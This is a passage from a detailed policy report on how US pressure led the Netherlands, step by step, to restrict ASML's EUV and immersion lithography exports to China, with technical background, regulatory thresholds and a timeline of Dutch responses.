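# US pressure on the Netherlands over ASML export controls as a model of allied consent

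## Why did Washington need Dutch consent to restrict chipmaking machines?

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that sells the most advanced type. Between 2018 and 2024 the US government persuaded and pressed the Dutch government to restrict which of these machines ASML could sell to China. US officials argued that China uses advanced chips in supercomputers that support its nuclear weapons and missile programmes, and they wanted to slow its progress in AI. The Dutch agreed in stages and under their own law, at some cost to ASML, the country's most valuable company.

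The case is also a close precedent for the more ambitious idea of an agreed limit on the number of AI chips made, or of the machines needed to make them. Such a limit would need the consent of the same few countries.

### What a lithography machine does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. For each layer, the chipmaker deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints the pattern, develops the film and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025. The lithography machine prints the pattern by projecting light through or off a mask, which is the blueprint for one layer, and shrinking the image onto the wafer. It then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

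Finer printing lets a chipmaker fit more transistors on a chip, so the resolution of the machine matters a great deal. ASML gives the standard formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25. To print smaller features, a chipmaker therefore needs light of a shorter wavelength, optics with a larger NA, or a process with a k1 closer to 0.25.

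Two types of machine matter for this story. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm) and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water is what lifts the aperture above 1, to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb that light, glass included, so EUV machines work with mirrors in a vacuum, and their aperture is much smaller. The shorter wavelength more than makes up for it:

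| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Resolution ASML quotes | k1 this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 36.5 nm | 0.26 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| EUV, newest ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Immersion machines had reached a resolution of 36.5 nm by 2007, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography*. That was within a nanometre of their physical limit, fifteen years before the US controls. Better engineering could make the machines faster and more accurate but could not make a single exposure much finer. Finer exposures required a new light source, EUV, which cost more than €6 billion to develop over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

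### How immersion machines can make 7 nm chips

"7 nm" is a label for a generation of chips (a "node"), not the width of anything on them. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats roughly every 40 nm. The smallest feature in the formula is half of such a repeat, so an immersion machine that resolves 36.5 nm can at best print lines every 73 nm in one exposure, which is too coarse for that wiring.

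Chipmakers get around the problem by splitting a layer over several exposures. They print every second line, process the wafer, then print the missing lines in the gaps. In principle this halves the spacing to 36.5 nm, which is enough. ASML designed some of its immersion machines for this. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* presents that model as a tool for repeated patterning at advanced nodes.

When a critical layer is printed in several exposures, each added exposure needs its own mask and another round of coating, developing and etching, and takes up machine time. Each exposure must also align with the previous one to within a few nanometres, because a misplaced edge can ruin the whole chip. An EUV machine prints the same layer in one exposure, with fewer masks and steps and a higher share of working chips.

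A ban on EUV sales alone makes 7 nm chips more expensive for China to produce but doesn't stop it from making them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, reached this conclusion in 2021 and recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse licences to China for both EUV and immersion machines, to slow Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips "at scale".

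The analyst Dylan Patel has pointed out that with enough repetition, even machines older than immersion lithography could reach such sizes. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that this might be true in theory but doubts that anyone could do it at a competitive quantity, quality and price. Wherever governments draw the line, then, they are mostly choosing how much advanced chips will cost China and how many it can make.

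### ASML, Nikon and Canon

ASML has all of the EUV market and about 83% of the overall lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) cites ASML's own figure of roughly 90% for its share of the immersion market. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines. Even the most advanced chips still depend on DUV machines, the category that includes immersion, to print most of their layers, while EUV prints only the most intricate ones.

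The other two suppliers, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese. Canon competes only in older, coarser types of machine, since only Nikon and ASML build machines that use 193 nm light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*. Nikon sold 22 new and 5 refurbished chip lithography machines in the year to March 2026, in a world market of about 570. None of the new ones was an immersion machine, according to van Gerven's *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (2026). But Nikon (2026) still offers an immersion model for the most critical layers and says interest from several large chipmakers is growing.

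US officials therefore needed Dutch consent, with Japanese consent as a safeguard. If the Netherlands had restricted immersion machines without Japan, Chinese chipmakers would have turned to Nikon, though it is unclear how much that would have helped them. A factory full of ASML machines cannot easily add a rival's, because the new machine has to align its pattern with layers that an ASML machine printed. Still, the Dutch government would have had good reason to stop cooperating if it saw ASML lose orders to Nikon.

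No US company makes these lithography machines, so the US government had no domestic supply to withhold. It could still restrict American parts and staff, and claim authority over foreign-made goods that contain US technology.

### Export licences and servicing

An export licence is government permission to sell a listed item abroad. Officials can grant it, attach conditions or refuse. They can also announce in advance that they will normally refuse, a policy called "presumption of denial" that amounts to a ban in practice. The country the goods leave from makes this decision, so a machine leaving ASML's factory in Veldhoven needs a Dutch licence.

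Most governments that control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses take their lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus which of these goods to control. In 2022 its list included EUV machines but not immersion machines. The list covers machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or a smallest feature of 45 nm or less, but it calculates feature size with a version of the resolution formula that fixes k1 at 0.35. For an immersion machine, this gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50 nm, so the list doesn't cover it, although real machines print much finer features. The formula also ignores repeated patterning. Changing the list requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, so the Dutch government would have to impose any licence requirement for immersion machines itself.

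Control over sales also extends to machines that customers already own, because lithography machines need continuing support. Their optics warm up under repeated pulses of light and need constant correction, their performance depends on ASML's software, and many of their parts come from a single supplier. With that support, the machines last for decades. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support a model from the early 1990s until at least 2035. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.

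A government that controls spare parts, maintenance and updates can still influence chip production on machines sold years ago. The 2021 commission argued for refusing licences partly on the grounds that Chinese firms would find it harder to repair or replace the machines they had.

### The US controls of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted its own companies first. The new rule came from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making chips. For chip factories in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds:

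- logic chips (processors) of the 16 or 14 nm generation or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat in it;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, half-pitch being half the distance at which the pattern repeats;
- NAND flash, the long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

The rule treats equipment according to what it can do. Eleven types are useful only for chips beyond the thresholds, and Allen and Benson write that none of them had a foreign substitute. Selling these to any buyer in China requires a licence. Chinese-owned companies face a presumption of denial, while officials judge applications from the Chinese plants of trusted foreign companies case by case. A much longer list of equipment works for both old and new chips, and the restrictions on it depend on which factory will use it. SMIC, China's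 leading maker of logic chips, could still buy such equipment for its 28 nm plants but not for its 14 nm plants. The restrictions also cover components and expertise, and US citizens and residents need a licence to support production at the restricted factories.

US officials had consulted allies beforehand but did not wait for them. Allen and Benson say this was because Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

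### The two commitments Washington needed

Acting alone left the US policy with two weaknesses. Allen and Benson infer from them two things that US negotiators wanted from the Netherlands and Japan, and their sources confirmed that the January 2023 understanding included both.

One commitment was to stop selling advanced lithography machines to China. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, and China's best lithography company was more than fifteen years behind them. If China could no longer buy from either country, it would have no other source of advanced machines.

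The other commitment was not to replace the American equipment that US companies could no longer sell to China. US firms dominate several steps of chipmaking other than lithography, including deposition, etching and process control. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly not competed with them, because a rival product would have cost billions of dollars to develop and won a small, unprofitable share of the market. Once the October rule stopped US firms from selling this equipment to China, a Dutch or Japanese company could have had that large market to itself, used the income to develop new products, and later challenged US firms everywhere else. The United States would then have lost revenue and faced new competitors, and China would still have had the equipment.

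CSIS estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, because the same paper puts the development cost in the billions or tens of billions, and products that expensive to develop rarely appear within two years. Even if replacement had taken longer, the US controls would have gradually lost their effect as long as one capable ally stayed outside them, and US companies would have borne the cost.

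Restricting lithography also meant that the Dutch would lose existing orders, whereas refusing to replace American equipment meant giving up business that mostly did not exist yet. China still accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29% in 2025, while controls were in force.

### Why a state might agree

Besides losing sales, the Netherlands risked retaliation from China. In March 2023 China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that the restrictions would "not be without consequences". A government may accept such losses and risks at an ally's request because it shares the ally's worry, fears what the ally will do if it refuses, or gets something in return.

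Some evidence suggests that the Dutch government shared Washington's worry. When the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls on DUV machines that month, she gave parliament three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that her letter mentioned neither the United States nor China. This is weak evidence on its own, because a government that had yielded to pressure would be unlikely to tell its parliament, and leaving both countries out also made Chinese retaliation less likely.

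A US threat to apply its own rules to ASML's machines could win Dutch consent even if Dutch ministers saw little danger in the sales. If US officials could carry out the threat, refusing might not save the orders, and the Dutch government would lose its say over which ones to allow, so consenting would be less bad than refusing.

The Netherlands might restrict exports in exchange for security or commercial benefits. It relies on the United States for its defence through NATO, and might cooperate to protect that relationship. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on its list of firms that need a licence to receive US goods. This hindered a potential competitor of ASML, and Allen and Benson think it probably helped to win over the Dutch and the Japanese.

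These motives can coexist. A minister may believe that the sales are dangerous and still not act until an ally applies pressure. But the motives lead to different expectations about what the government will do later. A government that shares the worry would keep and enforce its restrictions after the pressure eases. One that gave in to a threat would do as little as it could, and resist once the consequences of defiance seemed tolerable. One that struck a bargain would become less supportive if the United States stopped delivering its side.

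## What did the Netherlands agree to restrict, and how was agreement reached?

In 2019 the Dutch government let a single export licence lapse. By April 2025 it required licences for ASML's main immersion machines, their software and spare parts, and a range of other chipmaking equipment. These restrictions are documented in Dutch regulations, letters to parliament and ASML's announcements to investors. No joint text from the US-Dutch talks is public, and accounts of the talks come from press reports that rely on unnamed officials.

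### The EUV licence of 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government followed its ordinary procedure in giving ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a customer in China. The sale needed a licence because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list. ASML never named the customer, but press reports identified it as SMIC.

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, an investigation from January 2020, gives the fullest account of the US campaign against the sale. The Commerce Department first checked whether the US could block the sale itself, but American components did not make up more than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold for US licensing, so US officials had to persuade the Dutch to stop it. The two sides held at least four rounds of talks, and US defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss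 the security risks. On a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter with the Dutch delegation when Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. Rutte also received a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology.

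By then the licence had expired unused, on 30 June 2019, according to a public Dutch database that Reuters consulted. The database recorded no new licence in the next eight weeks, the usual period for considering a renewal. The intelligence report therefore cannot have caused the licence to lapse, but it reached Rutte while a renewal was still possible. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the Dutch government refused to discuss the case, and it is unclear why ASML had not shipped the machine while the licence was valid.

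This was an easy way for the Dutch government to agree, since it needed no new law or formal rejection and made no announcement. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) dates the restriction of EUV sales to 2019. Some later accounts wrongly attribute the restriction to the US government. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, writes that US rules imposed in 2019 stopped the sales, but US officials had failed to find a rule that applied.

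On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for judging exports of semiconductor technology, and informed parliament in confidence the same day. Schreinemacher described it publicly two years later, in a letter in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), an export policy file kept by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. She wrote that the ordinary test for dual-use goods, which looks mainly at the risk of undesirable end use, was inadequate for a technology present in everything from refrigerators to weapons. The framework added strategic dependence and technological leadership to the test. She repeated these goals to parliament in March 2023.

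The 2020 framework is better evidence of a real Dutch concern than the 2023 letter. The cabinet adopted it in private, almost two years before the US rules of October 2022, so it was not written to please Washington or calm Beijing. But it came after the EUV campaign, and American intelligence and arguments may have helped create the concern.

### The talks of 2022

US officials next asked the Dutch to restrict sales to China of immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV equipment. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, raised the matter on a trip to the Netherlands and Belgium in late May and early June 2022, when he also met ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in Veldhoven. Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022) reported that US officials wanted the Dutch to bar ASML from selling some of its older DUV machines to China and were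 concentrating on immersion.

This was a much bigger request than the one in 2018. ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, but Chinese factories already depended on DUV machines to make ordinary chips for cars, phones and computers. Wennink opposed a ban, arguing that the technology was mature. That June, Rutte said he was against reconsidering trade relations with China and that the EU should develop its own China policy.

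Parliament learned little about the request. Laurens Dassen, a member for the pro-European party Volt, asked whether Graves had requested a ban on DUV exports at a meeting with Schreinemacher on 1 June. Schreinemacher replied on 8 November that the conversation was confidential (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2022). She confirmed regular talks with the United States about exports of advanced technology, and answered yes when asked whether the proposed ban might also have economic motives.

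By then the US had issued its 7 October controls, which affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. In her letter of 1 December, Schreinemacher wrote that in its talks with Washington the government aimed to remove uncertainty for Dutch companies and limit unforeseen effects on fair competition. Neither aim committed the government to restricting anything. But the letter had a confidential annex for members of parliament, and it prepared them for two closed briefings, on 1 and 8 December.

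In November she told the newspaper NRC that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment, the South China Morning Post reported. On the day of the second briefing, van Gerven (2022) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government might bar equipment able to make chips of the 14 nm generation or better. Members of parliament then asked whether the cabinet had agreed to restrictions. The government replied that it could not discuss talks with partner countries and that policy changes were not at issue for the moment. The reply may have been literally true, since the talks went on until late January, but it gave parliament a poor idea of how close a change was.

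In January 2023 Schreinemacher said on television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the US rules and was consulting European and Asian allies. She also acknowledged "justified worries", according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. Her public position left room for a deal in which the Dutch would choose what to restrict and would not act alone.

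### The understanding of January 2023

Rutte met President Joe Biden at the White House on 17 January 2023. Madhani and Corder (2023), in *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine*, reported that Biden was trying to win over the Netherlands and Japan together and had received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, the week before. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023) mentions "secure supply chains and critical technologies" after a longer passage on Ukraine, but doesn't mention export controls. The White House press secretary confirmed that export controls had come up when reporters asked, according to the International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023).

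Ten days later, on Friday 27 January, officials from the three countries finished their talks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion machines to China and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments did not plan to announce the deal, and needed months to put the restrictions into law. Earlier that day Rutte had said that if anything came of the talks, it was "questionable if this will be made very visible".

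The next day, ASML (2023) referred only to "steps" towards an agreement between governments, and said the governments still had to work out the details and legislate. In February the company said that the terms remained confidential, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

By not announcing a deal with Washington, the Dutch government could give China less reason to retaliate and present the later regulation as its own decision. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing what the Dutch promised with what they did. The regulation published in June left out some immersion machines that US officials later restricted themselves. The Dutch may have delivered exactly what they had promised, or they may have interpreted a loose promise narrowly. US officials may also have raised their demands after Huawei released its Mate 60 phone in 2023 with a surprisingly advanced Chinese processor,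 which some analysts thought a DUV machine had helped to make.

### The letter of 8 March 2023

Schreinemacher told parliament on 8 March that the government would require licences for very specific technologies, including "the most advanced" immersion machines and some equipment for depositing layers of material. Her letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), cites technological developments and the geopolitical context as the reasons. She argued that as chipmaking technology advances, once-harmless exports can come to affect national and international security.

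She named neither the United States nor China, but she partly acknowledged outside influence. She wrote that the Netherlands had discussed the security of these exports with international partners, and that these talks had also shown that extra national controls were necessary. Readers who knew about the January talks could infer which countries she meant.

In December she had listed the third strategic goal as preserving Dutch technological leadership "and Western standards", but the March wording left out Western standards. In April, responding to a newspaper article about a Chinese warning, she called the measures "country-neutral", according to the Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023). The missing phrase is weak evidence on its own, but it fits a government that wanted to avoid any sign of taking sides.

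She described the choice of equipment as "surgical", meant to avoid needless disruption to supply chains and to respect fair competition between countries. This limited what the Dutch had granted, but only provisionally. According to Tweede Kamer records, she told parliament that spring that the government would consider further measures if exports of more common technology turned out to harm security. The government extended the controls to older machines eighteen months after the March letter.

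Schreinemacher planned to propose the controls to the Wassenaar group, but expected Russia to block them. At the same time, she would create a national control list, which EU law allows on grounds of public security or human rights. She used a ministerial order, which does not require a vote in parliament. This made it much easier for the government to keep a promise it had made in private, because a new act would have needed a public debate and a majority, and ministers would have faced months of questions about what they had told the Americans.

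After the letter, ASML still had no exact definition of "most advanced", and told investors that it took the phrase to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

### What the 2023 regulation covers

The government published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023, and the order took effect on 1 September. It prohibits the export of listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The order does not mention China. "Export" means leaving the EU, so a sale to Taiwan or the United States needs a licence, but a sale to Germany does not.

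The list defines lithography machines by performance and not by model. A machine that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- it can print features of 45 nm or less;
- its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less.

The Dutch order keeps the Wassenaar list's feature-size limit of 45 nm but sets the constant k1 at 0.25 instead of 0.35. This lowers an immersion machine's calculated feature size from 50 nm to 35.7 nm, which brings it within the limit. Under the Dutch formula, a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least 193 × 0.25 / 45 = 1.07 to reach 45 nm. Only immersion machines have one that high, so machines that use the same light without water remain outside the limit.

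The overlay condition then takes the older immersion machines back out of the controls. Overlay measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer, and a lower number is better. The Dutch chose this measure, which tracks how well a machine can do the repeated patterning needed for 7 nm chips and has little to do with how fine a single exposure is.

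ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identifies the products that meet the thresholds as the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML's other DUV systems, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, needed no Dutch licence. That was a significant gap, since ASML marketed a version of the 1980i for repeated patterning at advanced nodes. Chinese factories could still buy machines that performed only slightly worse than the 1.50 nm limit.

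Besides lithography, the order covers several kinds of equipment for depositing very thin layers or growing silicon crystals on a wafer. It also covers EUV pellicles, which are membranes that keep dust off an EUV mask, and the equipment to make them. The deposition entries are consistent with Allen and Benson's account of the January understanding, in which the Dutch also promised not to replace American equipment. They do not prove that account, because Dutch firms also sell advanced deposition equipment and Schreinemacher had listed deposition among the fields where the Netherlands leads.

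The order also requires licences for specially designed parts and accessories for all of this equipment, for software, and for the technology needed to develop, make or use the equipment. This mattered in 2024, when US officials asked the Dutch to stop the servicing of machines already in China.

The reasons in the explanatory note are narrower than those in the March letter. According to the note, the equipment helps to make advanced chips that can contribute crucially to military applications, including high-grade weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction, and the government must be able to check the end user in advance. The note also refers to the long-term security interests of the Netherlands "and allies". It omits technological leadership, one of the three goals in the March letter, probably because EU law would not accept it as grounds for a national control. A government has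 to give legally permitted reasons, so the note is a poor guide to what moved the ministers.

The government expected exporters to apply for 24 licences at first and about 20 a year after that. It estimated the one-off administrative cost to business at between €188,000 and €334,000, not including lost sales.

### The end of deliveries to China

The order did not formally ban any exports, and the government said it would judge each application on its merits, as it had before. In practice, ASML received licences to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models to Chinese customers only until the end of 2023, according to Global Times' *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023). TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) adds that the company expected to receive essentially no licences for Chinese customers from 1 January 2024.

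No new rule took effect on 1 January, though press reports often give that date as the start of a Dutch ban. The licence requirement had applied since September, but the existing licences ran out on 1 January and ASML did not expect new ones. In practice, the restriction depends on how officials decide individual applications, which the government does not discuss. Such a restriction is easy to hide and tighten, and a later government could relax it without changing the regulation.

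The grace period allowed ASML to honour its contracts, but it also let Chinese chipmakers take delivery of the best immersion machines for eleven months after the January understanding. The delay was a drawback for Washington because Chinese companies were already stocking up.

In the last weeks of 2023, US officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments that it had licences for, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. The Dutch government then withdrew part of a licence. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, confirms that the revocation covered shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023 and affected a small number of customers in China. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) put the price of these machines at €80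 million to €90 million each.

Bloomberg reported that ASML cancelled the shipments at the request of US officials, while ASML said the Dutch government revoked the licence. These accounts could both be true if they describe different shipments, or successive stages of the same ones. Under the 2023 order, the minister can withdraw a licence for reasons of national foreign or security policy, so Dutch officials had the power to act within days. They used it to block a few machines when the licences had only weeks left to run.

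### The request to stop servicing

By early 2024 the Dutch had blocked new sales of the most advanced immersion machines to China, but those already in China still needed parts, software and repairs. On 27 March 2024 the US government said it was trying to persuade the Netherlands and other allies to stop servicing advanced machines in China. The same day China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, urged the new Dutch trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, to "uphold the spirit of contract" and help companies meet their obligations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Tells Netherlands to Continue Servicing Chip Tools, Pushes Back on Controls* (2024).

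The request went further than the earlier ones because it concerned machines that ASML had sold legally before the controls took effect. A country that stops repairing machines loses future business, as it would by stopping sales, but it also damages the factories of customers who bought in good faith and gives all other customers reason to doubt that their own machines will be repaired.

Alan Estevez, the US export controls chief, planned to raise the matter with Dutch officials and ASML on 8 April (Taipei Times, 2024). The Dutch were reluctant to make a blanket decision. *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports* (Financial Express, 2024), a Reuters analysis from the eve of the meeting, predicted that they would instead be slow to approve maintenance requests from China and quick to deny them.

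The 2023 order already covered parts, software and technology, so servicing the newest machines required licences. Dutch officials could therefore restrict servicing case by case, without a new rule or a public reply to Washington. But the order controls what leaves the Netherlands, so it applies more clearly to a spare part or software update sent from Veldhoven than to the work of an engineer who is already in China.

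In late August Bloomberg reported that the government would restrict servicing after all. According to van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, the plan was thought to concern the most advanced immersion machines, whose maintenance and spare parts licences the government would not renew when they expired at the end of the year. Two weeks later the foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning additional servicing restrictions, explaining that it already vetted parts, software and technology under the licence requirement (Taipei Times, 2024).

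These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a ministry that declines to renew a licence adds no restriction in the legal sense, yet the customer still gets no parts. It is unclear whether the government went through with the reported plan, but it never announced the general halt US officials had asked for, and it kept the power to refuse.

### The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i

The next extension began with US action in October 2023, when the US government began restricting shipments of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contain some American parts. ASML now had to deal with two licensing authorities, depending on the model, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

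The government responded by bringing both models under its own rules. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), published on 6 September, adds to those rules immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. It took effect on 7 September, although the ministry told reporters the date was 6 September.

| ASML machine | Place in the Dutch thresholds | Dutch licence required |
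|---|---|---|
| EUV | Wavelength below 193 nm | Already in 2018 |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | From 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Overlay above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | From 7 September 2024 |
| Immersion machines with poorer overlay | Overlay above 2.40 nm | No |
| DUV machines without immersion | Smallest feature above 45 nm | No |

Reinette Klever, trade minister in the cabinet that had since taken office, justified the extension in terms close to those of 2023. According to a translation of the explanatory note, machines in the new range "can also be relevant" to advanced chips with military uses. But these models were not new, and the government had left them out a year earlier when it made a supposedly precise selection. The note contains no new facts about them. The main change since then was that Washington had begun requiring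 export licences for them.

ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) presented the extension as a "technical change". The company would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government" for export licenses for these two models, and it expected no effect on its finances. This suggests that ASML expected Dutch officials to refuse roughly the same sales that US officials were already refusing.

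With the change, the Dutch government regained the decision over exports of products made in Veldhoven and could decide differently from Washington. In exchange, it took on the work and the political blame of enforcing a limit it had not originally wanted. The Dutch requirement was broader in form than the American one, since it applied to every customer outside the EU and not just to certain factories. Whether it was stricter depends on how the government decides individual applications. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that each application would be assessed separately and that "this is not an export ban". The government expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

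The extension also gave the Dutch government more control over servicing. The 2024 order covers specially designed parts, software and technology for the newly listed machines, so from September ASML also needed Dutch licences to send these items for the 1970i and 1980i. Five months after Estevez's visit, the government had still not agreed to stop servicing, but it could now do so for many more machines.

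### The additions of April 2025

Klever extended the list again on 15 January 2025, six weeks after the United States tightened its own rules. The changes took effect on 1 April. She said in the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) that the government saw increased security risks from uncontrolled exports of this equipment, and that the extension covered only a very limited number of technologies.

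The full list is in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025). Among the additions are:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers;
- systems that measure the alignment of layers to within 0.5 nm;
- further types of deposition and cleaning equipment;
- software that uses computer models to improve the patterns on DUV masks;
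- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1%, measured in wafers per hour.

The measuring systems and mask software help a chipmaker get more out of the immersion machines it already has. A factory that can measure alignment precisely throws away fewer chips. Many of the additions are in fields where US companies are strong, so the 2025 list did more than the earlier ones to keep Dutch suppliers from filling gaps left by American firms.

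Most of the Dutch thresholds concern how fine or accurate a machine is, but the control on output upgrades concerns how much it produces. By requiring a licence for gains as small as 1%, the Dutch had begun to control the number of chips that foreign factories could make on machines they already owned.

No specific US request for these additions is public, but the US evidently applied pressure. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that a week after the announcement, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Donald Trump. He added that the two countries were "aligned" on China. Schoof was far more candid than Rutte and Schreinemacher had been. His two remarks are compatible, since a government can agree with an ally about a danger and still need pressure to act on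 it.

The Dutch list has since shrunk because the EU took over part of it. From 15 November 2025, the common EU control list includes immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The Netherlands still controls the 1970i, the 1980i and the output upgrades at the national level.

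### What each request produced

The delays below run from the first known US request to the date the Dutch restriction took effect. The last two rows start from the US rule that came before the Dutch measure, because no dated request is public. The longest delay was for the newer immersion machines, for which the Dutch had to create a new legal control and gave ASML time to complete its contracts. The Dutch moved fastest when they could use an existing power.

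| What the US wanted | Dutch response | Delay | What remained permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the EUV sale to a Chinese customer (2018) | Licence expired on 30 June 2019 and the government did not renew it | Between 6 and 18 months | All DUV sales, including immersion |
| Bar sales of immersion machines to China (around 1 June 2022) | Understanding on 27 January 2023; licences required from 1 September 2023 for the NXT:2000i and later models | 8 months to the understanding, 15 to the regulation, 19 to the expected end of deliveries | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i and older machines without a Dutch licence; newer models under licence until the end of 2023 |
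| Cancel some licensed shipments early (late 2023) | Partial revocation of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | Weeks | Shipments under the rest of the licence until the end of 2023 |
| Stop servicing advanced machines already in China (public by 27 March 2024) | No general halt; case-by-case licences for parts, software and technology, extended to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in September 2024 | No general halt announced; just over 5 months to the extension | Servicing under licence; servicing of unlisted machines |
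| Restrict the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i (US rule of October 2023) | Dutch licences required from 7 September 2024 | Nearly 11 months | Sales that Dutch officials approve case by case |
| Restrict more supporting equipment (US rules of December 2024; no specific request public) | Licences required from 1 April 2025 for added inspection, measuring, deposition and cleaning equipment, software and output upgrades | 4 months | Sales under licence; equipment below the thresholds |

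## How did the threat of US rules on foreign-made machines work?

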